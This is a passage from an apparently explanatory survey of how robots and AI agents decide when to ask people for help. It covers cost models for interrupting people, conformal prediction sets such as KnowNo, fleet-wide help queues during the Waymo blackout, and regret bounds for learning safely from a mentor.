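If asking now adds 0.2 to the chance of success but leads to three extra calls in total, asking is worthwhile only when the penalty per call, r, is below about 0.067. A program tries different values of r until the expected number of calls fits the budget, much as a planner that penalizes risk adjusts its multiplier. The same set of recorded runs works for every budget. The researchers then train a language model to copy the resulting decisions on new tasks.

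The table shows the results on the harder tasks, with a stronger model as the helper.

| When the agent gets help | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When estimated success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Learned rule, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

The learned rule gained most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the calls. But there were only 40 test tasks, so its lead over random calls was just six tasks and could partly be luck. When the penalty for each call was low, the program predicted 1.1 calls per task but the agent made 2.2, which would be a serious overrun if each call took up a person's time.

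### A robot that learns when to call its operator

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested learned requests for help with real people. Their robot explored an unfamiliar area and could ask an operator to mark a point on the map for it to head towards. The researchers used 134 simulated missions to train a network to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after an intervention. Another part of the network learned when to send an alert, taking into account the effects on the rest of the mission.

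In the real test, 20 participants each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned rule to decide when to send an alert.

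| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned rule, the robot explored 14% more area than with the fixed rule and sent 37% fewer alerts. It mostly asked for help when it expected to make little progress alone, and more often if it also expected the operator's help to work. This matches the calculation for the hospital porter, where asking is worthwhile only if V_help is far enough above V_alone, so even a robot that expects to fail alone should not call someone who can't improve its chances.

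A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself without help. To check, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with one. The participants were mostly novices, so the field results provide little evidence about experienced operators, who may notice a stuck robot without an alert.

### Trust

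The differences in trust between the three sessions were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule may have scored slightly higher because people could see that the robot had stopped, which made its alerts easy to understand. Half an hour with a robot is too short to show the effect of hundreds of requests.

A request can affect whether the person answers the next one. Suppose asking the hospital porter carries a penalty of 1 and the porter comes with probability 0.6, so that asking is worth 0.26 more than taking the corridor. If one request irritates the porter enough to lower that probability to 0.5 for the next ten requests, each of those is worth only 0.05 more than the corridor. The robot then loses about 2.1 over those ten requests, far more than the 0.26 it gained from the first. A planner can account for this by including the porter's trust in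 the state. The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it has to infer it from how often and how quickly the porter responds.

A supervisor who trusts a robot too much may approve its requests without checking them, and then the robot can't learn from an approval whether the action is safe. Theorems about agents that learn from a mentor usually assume that the mentor's own actions are safe, but that assumption doesn't cover approvals given out of habit.

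### Searching before asking

A software agent can often look for a missing fact before it interrupts anybody. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when it should stop searching. In their running example, an agent making a purchase doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The answer is in old records with probability p, and if so, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

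q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after five failures the next search has a 2% chance.

Sending a question costs κ for the interruption, and an answer costs a further η for the person's time. The person is available in each period with probability a, each period of delay costs w, and each search costs c. For an agent that has nothing else to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan is to search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. After sending the question, the agent should continue to search while the person is unavailable as long as

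q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

The left-hand side is the chance that the search succeeds multiplied by the saving if it does, which is the person's time and an average wait of 1/a periods.

For w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, an agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. An agent that has not yet asked should do so at once if κ, the cost of interrupting, is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. In the last case it searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because only a search before asking can make the interruption unnecessary.

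An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. Suppose the answer is in the records with probability 0.5, one search shows whether it is there, and κ is 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent that still has one period of work should ask at once. If the manager is available, the agent can work while it receives the answer, whereas a search would have delayed the work. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Asking fewer questions therefore does not always mean that an agent is using people's time well.

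The same is true of letting an agent withdraw a question when it finds the answer itself. This might spare the manager, but here it also raises the chance of an answer from 0.5 to 0.75, because asking early no longer ends the agent's search. The total cost still falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55.

### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents rely on one person for help, the other agents must wait while that person answers one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by considering each task separately can always identify the best one to answer first. In their example, agents handling purchases can search the records or ask a manager. Purchase A is urgent, and its answer is probably in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If a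 third purchase arrives whose answer only the manager knows, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free to answer the third question.

Their method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, penalizes each question for the delay it causes other agents. It solves the problem exactly for every pair of tasks and adds up the extra penalties from sharing the person. If two agents can do nothing until the person answers, the extra penalty is the smaller of their delay penalties per period, divided by a. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a = 0.5, the extra penalty is 2, because the less urgent task waits two more periods on average.

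On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. With 48 tasks, its cost was 12% lower than that of a version that ignored the delays to other agents.

Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out sets of four purchases with a scripted manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, agents that ignored one another never searched and asked four questions per set. Coordinated agents made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, saving an average of 11% per set. A search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. Success saved one waiting agent about 4.5, so searching was not worthwhile for that agent alone. If a second agent was also waiting, success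 could save another four periods, which made the search worthwhile.

The measured saving is close to the 9% that the model predicts, but it is imprecise because there were only ten sets per setting. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the manager's availability in one period is unrelated to availability in the next. Underestimating availability by 0.2 raised the policy's cost by as much as 10% in individual cases. The model's agent never acts on a guess, although in practice an agent could go ahead when only one option remained in its prediction set, which is built to contain the right option with a stated probability.

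### When a whole fleet asks at once

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's whole fleet needed remote help for the same reason, and staff fell behind in replying. Waymo says it introduced the remote confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It attributes most of the gridlock to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. Its account does not include the number of requests, the number of staff answering them or how long the cars waited.

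City officials later supplied some of the missing detail, citing Waymo data that showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. These figures don't contradict Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, since a car can wait a long time and still cross successfully. But they show much more harm than the company's account suggests.

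Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute, and five requests a minute normally arrive. If a blackout raises this to 40 a minute for half an hour, 600 requests are waiting by the end, and a new request has to wait 30 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the staff need another 40 minutes to clear the queue. When the queue is longest, each minute that one person spends on a request delays 600 cars by three seconds each, or 30 car-minutes. On an ordinary day, the same request at the same junction would cause almost no delay to other cars.

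A car that assumes help will arrive promptly, because it usually does, will ask too often in a blackout. It also needs a safe fallback for when nobody replies, as the hospital robot had the corridor when the porter didn't come. The fleet's cars could raise their threshold for asking as the queue grows. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that when staff are short, OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents refer cases to people. But a car with a higher threshold crosses more junctions unchecked, which is safe only if its own judgement is good enough.

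More staff would also shorten the queue. In the example above, keeping up with the surge would take 40 staff, while five could handle a normal day. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. It also reports that Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

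Waymo's remedy of giving every car information about power outages could do more, because one shared fact might replace hundreds of separate questions. But the cars could also fail together in a new way, since wrong information about an outage would reach the whole fleet at once.

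## Asking when several options remain plausible

Whether a question is worth a person's time depends partly on how likely the agent is to choose wrongly without asking. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can carry either one, but it doesn't know which the person means, and the metal one could start a fire. If both bowls are plausible, it should ask. A language model can rate each option, but its ratings are often overconfident, so the robot needs to know how low a rating must be before it can ignore an option. Conformal prediction sets that limit using the model's ratings of the right option in cases where the answer is known.

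### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The method is attractive mainly because it assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

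The designer sets aside N solved cases that the model has not trained on. The score of each case is 1 minus the model's rating of the right option, so a high score means the model gave the right option a low rating. The designer sorts the scores and picks a permitted error ε. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new case, the prediction set contains every option with a rating of at least 1 − q.

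With 99 cases and a permitted error of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every option rated at least 0.15.

| Ratings in the new case | Options in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 | Asks which of the two |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | Acts |

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) justifies the cut-off by ranking the new case's score among the 99 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90/100 chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, or slightly more if scores can tie. When the score is within that limit, the right option has a rating of at least 0.15 and is in the set. Coverage is the share of new cases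 in which the set contains the right option.

A bad model makes the robot ask more often, but it doesn't lower the coverage. If the 90th smallest score were 0.98, the set would include every option rated at least 0.02. The second case in the table would then have three options in its set, so the robot would ask.

The number of solved cases limits how small the permitted error ε can be. With 99 cases the minimum is 0.01, and the cut-off is then the single worst score. An ε of 0.001 requires at least 999 cases. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the designer might have collected, and about one such set in 20 would produce a cut-off with coverage below 85%.

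### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, chooses each action in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples, and writes four different options for the next action.
2. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
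3. The model has to say which option is correct with a single letter. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's rating.
4. If the prediction set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. Rating whole sentences instead made the robot ask for help on every instruction with a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of them with letters.

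KnowNo uses 400 solved cases, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. To be 99% sure that this particular set gives at least 85% coverage, the researchers have to choose the cut-off for a target of about 89%.

Because errors compound over several steps, KnowNo treats a whole task as one case and scores it by its worst step. If the model rated the right options in a three-step task at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The robot then applies the cut-off derived from these scores at every step. If the worst step passes, they all do, so in at least 1 − ε of tasks the set contains the right option at every step.

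The failure rate ε still applies even though the robot's own actions affect what it sees next, while the solved cases follow the right actions throughout. As long as every set has contained the right option, the robot has also followed the right actions, alone or with help. Its situation stops matching the solved cases only after the first miss, and that task already counts as a failure under ε. However, the worst step tends to be worse in longer tasks, which loosens the cut-off and leads to more questions.

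### Tests in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls, following instructions that contained an unclear word, number or position. The target success rate was 85%. Over 200 trials of each kind of instruction, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any of the other methods.

The main alternative to KnowNo, Simple Set, treats the model's ratings as accurate and adds options, starting with the highest-rated, until their ratings sum to the target. At some success levels it needed 24 percentage points more help than KnowNo. Ensemble Set counts how often the model picks each option in 20 runs with different examples. It did well at some levels, but it takes 20 times as much computing, and sometimes none of the runs picked the right option. Two other methods prompt the model to state which options are possible or whether it is certain, but an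 operator cannot adjust these methods to reach a chosen success rate.

The researchers then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The other fetched, put away and disposed of things in an office kitchen. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans so they could compare how much help each method needed.

| Task and target | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Average set size | Asked for help |
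|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | none | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | none | never |

Most of the gain in success comes from asking at all. The choice of method mainly affects how often the robot asks, which KnowNo reduced by 14 percentage points in both tests. But KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to be available for nearly all of them. Simple Set reached 76% success with a nominal target of only 58%. With a nominal target of 75%, it asked on 87% of steps, which shows that the raw ratings are unreliable.

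### Comparison with a fixed threshold

A simpler rule is to act whenever the top rating reaches a fixed level, such as 0.8. This often gives the same result as a prediction set, but not always.

| Ratings | Prediction set, entry at 0.15 | Fixed threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | One option, so act | Ask |
| 0.82, 0.16, 0.01, 0.01 | Two options, so ask | Act |

More importantly, KnowNo's cut-off changes with the model. A fixed threshold of 0.8 keeps errors below 20% only if the model's ratings are calibrated, so it can produce different error rates with different models. When the researchers replaced KnowNo's original model with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

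A designer can also use solved cases to set a threshold for the top rating. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) does this for a small classifier that predicts what a language model will do but abstains when its top probability is below the threshold. Unlike a threshold, a prediction set also gives the robot a short list of options to ask about.

However, coverage is an average over all cases, including those where a person made the choice. In the kitchen test, KnowNo acted alone on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a task where it acted alone, it was wrong on 39% of those tasks. The true figure may be much lower, but errors made when the robot acts alone are the dangerous ones, because nobody checks the plan. When the robot asks and the right option is missing, the person can stop it, so the failure is usually harmless.

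### Fewer questions

If the ratings were true probabilities, KnowNo's sets would have the smallest possible average size, but a smaller average doesn't always mean fewer questions. Two sets of two options average 2 options and lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of four average 2.5 and lead to only one question.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to produce more sets with one option. It adds a penalty to the usual training for accuracy when the set contains both the right option and a rival. The penalty is roughly the amount by which the strongest rival's rating exceeds the entry level for the set. With an entry level of 0.15, a right option rated 0.60 and a rival rated 0.25, the penalty is 0.10. This penalty does not apply when the right option is missing, so the model first learns to include the right option and then to exclude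 rivals. The entry level is recalculated at intervals during training because the ratings keep changing.

In the reported results, the robot asks for help less often than with ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier method that also penalized large sets. The designer still has to calibrate the finished model on solved cases, so the coverage guarantee is unaffected. The robot chooses from a complete list of valid actions, so no option is missing, but this requires a known environment.

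### When new cases differ from the solved ones

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the solved ones, and even a change of software settings can break it. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% when they calibrated and tested the models with the same settings. They then calibrated with a different numerical precision or temperature (which controls how sharply a model favours its top answer) from the one used in testing. Coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case, although the models and the type of question were the same.

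In the first example above, halving the temperature squares the ratings and rescales them to sum to one, so 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 become about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. Only one option now reaches 0.15, so the robot acts instead of asking. One remedy that Doula and Mühlhäuser test is to calibrate separately for every combination of settings and use the loosest cut-off. This restores the guarantee for all the combinations tested, but it produces larger sets.

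Changes in the cases themselves can do more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models whose coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on patients from another source, against a target of 90%. For two of the models, nearly every set still contained exactly one option, so a robot with sets like these would rarely ask for help and would usually be wrong.

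A small change weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own method that the guarantee drops by at most ρ, the largest change in the probability of any event. The same argument applies to KnowNo, so a shift of 0.05 would lower a 90% guarantee to 85% at worst. But the operator rarely knows ρ.

If the operator knows roughly how the mix of cases has changed, the designer can reweight the solved cases. For instance, if drawer instructions made up 10% of the solved cases but make up 30% of the cases in use, each solved drawer case gets a weight of 3. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves bounds on the resulting error when the weights are estimates. Reweighting doesn't help with a kind of instruction that never appeared among the solved cases.

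The robot can also use adaptive conformal inference to keep adjusting its cut-off as it works. The ConstrainedZero planner adjusts its safety target in the same way. In *Green SARC* (2026), a system for predicting the costs of AI agents, a shift from short to long conversations made a fixed cut-off too cautious, so its coverage was 98.8% instead of 90%. Continual adjustment brought coverage back to 90.0%. But this method requires the right answer after each case, which a robot acting alone often never learns. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to robots that get expert feedback only some of the time.

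### Averages and serious errors

Even when nothing changes, a robot with 90% coverage overall can have much lower coverage in some situations. If 80% of instructions are clear and their sets always contain the right option, the robot can reach 90% with only 50% coverage on the unclear ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every situation separately. A designer can calibrate separately for a few broad types of instruction, but needs enough solved cases of each.

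An unclear instruction can also produce a set with only one option. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen examples, the instruction was to put "the soda" in "the drawer", but there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person wanted this, so the trial counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. A person who wanted the other drawer would have got the wrong result without being asked.

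Coverage also treats all wrong choices alike. A permitted error of 0.15 applies equally to putting a soda in the wrong drawer and putting a metal bowl in the microwave, so it does not specifically limit harmful failures. A designer could set a much smaller ε for any instruction that involves heat, or have the robot always ask about such instructions.

### The person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks for help on 60% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, the success rate can fall by up to 6 percentage points. For multi-step tasks, the proof also assumes that when several options are acceptable, the person picks the one the model rated highest. KnowNo lists the options from highest to lowest rated, but people may not pick the first acceptable one.

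People may do worse when they have to choose from a machine's short list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work that formalizes this concern. Someone who sees two bowls on a screen may pick one instead of saying the food should go in a dish. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still don't understand well how people use prediction sets.

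### Options that the robot can carry out

KnowNo's guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not its execution. In the kitchen test, 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, below the target of 85%. Its physical actions worked about 86% of the time, so a completion rate of about 75% would be expected (0.87 × 0.86).

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reduces this gap by taking the options from the robot's own control program. The program proposes ten sequences of movements, a learned model predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model describes the results. After merging duplicates, the system adds "none of the above" and forms a prediction set. The robot acts if the set contains one result and asks a question if it contains several. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its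 movements by hand and learns from the correction. The set has to include every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo's set needs only one, so the robot is less likely to guess between two things the person might have meant.

The system was tested on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins. The table shows the results for 20 ambiguous instructions.

| System | Succeeded | Carried out a wrong action | Rightly asked for help | Asked unnecessarily |
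|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar system without calibration | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| With prediction sets | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| After learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Prediction sets prevented most of the wrong actions. Learning from corrections then raised the success rate, but wrong actions also rose from two to four because the robot no longer stopped to ask for corrections. With 20 trials, that increase could be chance, but for a dangerous task, prediction sets without learning (the middle row) might be the best of the three. The system also assumes that the predicted results and their descriptions are correct.

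### Calibrating on whole tasks

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) count failures of the whole task, including those caused by movement errors. Their system, R2-VLA, controls a robot with a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. A second network predicts how far each movement will differ from an expert's. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, an expert chooses the movement.

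To set the threshold, the researchers run the robot on N test tasks with each of K candidate thresholds. If F tasks fail with a candidate, they calculate the probability of seeing F or fewer failures when the true failure rate is exactly ε, the highest rate permitted. They accept the candidate only if this probability is at most δ/K, where δ is the permitted chance of accepting any threshold whose true failure rate exceeds ε. With 100 tasks, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and ten candidates, a threshold passes only if at most 10 tasks fail, although ε corresponds to 20 failures. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that led to the fewest requests.

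In simulation, R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, and missed the other by about one percentage point. With one of the models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often but at random moments gave only 65.5%, so the system was choosing useful moments to ask. But it asked at 49% of its decision points. On the longest tasks, that share rose to 66%, and the system still succeeded only 42.7% of the time, which met the 40% target for those tasks.

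R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and uses them as examples later. Since this changes how the robot behaves, the researchers recalibrate the threshold on fresh tasks after every update. Each recalibration means running the tasks again and letting some of them fail, which is easy in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous with a real machine. The expert in these tests was another trained program, so the results don't show how well people would cope with so many requests.

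Sometimes no threshold passes the test. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) treats this as useful information. Its detector warns when a robot is about to fail, and calibration sets the detector's threshold to meet targets for both false alarms and failures caught in time. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target, the detector could not support the requested rates, so calibration gave no threshold. An operator who learns this before deployment can accept a lower target, improve the robot or leave the decisions to a person.

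## Learning from a mentor when errors cannot be undone

When one failure can destroy a machine or kill someone, an agent can learn from a mentor, a person who already knows how to act safely. The agent must eventually stop asking for help, because a mentor who makes every decision could do the job without it. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent can both learn safely from a mentor and eventually stop asking.

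### Regret and the two doors

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the total reward a reference plan would have earned minus the total the agent earned. The reference may be the best possible plan or the mentor's plan. If the best route earns 9 per trip and the hospital robot earns 8,800 over its first 1,000 trips, its regret is 200, or 0.2 per trip. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that average regret per round approaches zero.

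Proofs that an algorithm has low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as a reference plan, usually assume that the agent can recover from every error or that somebody returns it to the start after each attempt. Other proofs compare the agent with the reference plan only from the agent's present situation. By that standard, a robot that has fallen down the stairs has no further regret if it then does as well as any robot could from there. A trap is a state from which the agent can never make up what it has lost. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with either kind of guarantee for a wide enough class of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

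Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. Behind one it will earn 1 per round forever, behind the other it will earn nothing, and it cannot come back. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T when the left door is the good one and pT when the right door is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no way of choosing works in both cases. Waiting outside gives a regret of T in both cases, unlike in the example with the two switches, where the agent could avoid irreversible harm by leaving both alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor can solve it completely by opening the good door once.

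### Delegating doubtful actions

Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can let an advisor choose individual actions, without assuming resets or a world free of traps. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take a best long-run action with probability greater than ε. It can otherwise be a poor guide. In a world without traps, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough, so the agent cannot do well just by delegating every action.

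The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best plan for that hypothesis. This is called posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet dropped. If every one of them gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state, the agent takes it. The action should be safe, since the advisor never enters a trap.
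3. Otherwise it delegates, and observes what the advisor does and what happens next.
4. It updates its beliefs after every action and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a limit η.

Suppose the hospital robot has two hypotheses. Under the first, the ramp is safe and the best route, and the porter takes it 30% of the time. Under the second, the ramp is a trap and the porter never takes it. The robot draws the first hypothesis and wants to use the ramp, but the second is still possible, so it lets the porter choose. If the porter takes the ramp, the robot can rule out the second hypothesis. If the porter takes the corridor, the probability of the first falls from 0.5 to 0.41. With η = 0.01, the robot drops the first hypothesis after 13 delegations in which the porter avoids the ramp. If the ramp is safe, this happens about 1% of the time, and the robot then loses a good route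 but harms nobody.

Dropping a true hypothesis can be more serious when that hypothesis identifies a trap. Kosoy shows that the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). A smaller η lowers this chance but makes the agent delegate more.

The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the agent at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and the total amount to learn is finite. With η chosen well, total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and delegations by a factor of 10, so both decrease per step.

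The constants are large, though. For ten hypotheses, five actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is below the worst possible regret only if the horizon exceeds about 35 million steps, even with an unspecified constant in it set to 1. The agent may do much better than the bound guarantees. Kosoy's analysis also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the agent to a particular horizon in advance.

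### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ignore ordinary reward and consider only catastrophes, which they define as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed robot or a serious medical error. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

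When an agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances in each round, it is not enough for the average regret per round to approach zero. An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each round has only a 0.368 chance of surviving 1,000 of them. If the risk per round is 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, it falls toward zero as T grows. But over a million rounds, the risk is 0.001 per round, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is practically zero.

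Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. Because an agent cannot take back a risk it has already run, this requires it to be more careful from the first round when it has a longer job ahead.

### A mentor whose choices follow no pattern

In general, no agent can meet this requirement without constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some world where the mentor never would.

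In the proof, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky action, and a separate coin toss decides which is which. Asking the mentor in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in another. The risk of the risky action rises from zero at the edges of a section to L/(2f) in the middle, where f is the number of sections and L is the maximum rate at which the risk can change.

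Suppose L = 1 and an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, which are divided among 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.000025, but 450,000 of them leave about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds, because with fewer sections than questions the agent could ask in all of them, and with too many sections each error would be nearly harmless.

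### Conditions for asking less and less

The agent in this proof fails because the mentor's policy can switch actions arbitrarily often. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by requiring the policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity.

The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of two actions. For policies of the form "take the ramp if the floor is drier than some level", it is 1, because no such policy takes the ramp on the wetter of two days and the corridor on the drier. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations one at a time. For the same policies it is infinite, because the opponent can always choose a dampness between the wettest known ramp day and the driest known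 corridor day. The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that vary enough to stop an opponent from choosing them that precisely.

It also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. In situation x, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ must be nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′),

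where m(x) is the mentor's action in x and μ is the payoff.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of the policies that gave the wrong answer. In other rounds it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. Before following that policy, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action the policy recommends, and if there isn't one, it asks. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the search for a similar situation limits the damage from each mistake. Under these conditions, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero as T grows.

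### Earning reward in a world with traps

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still earn little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking its mentor for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answer this with three reductions, each showing that a good algorithm for one problem yields a good algorithm for a harder one.

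The first paper takes any learner that normally sees the mentor's action after every round and shows that it still does well if it sees the action only in randomly chosen rounds. The second adds a rule that the agent asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations, and shows that this agent avoids catastrophe. The third proves that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

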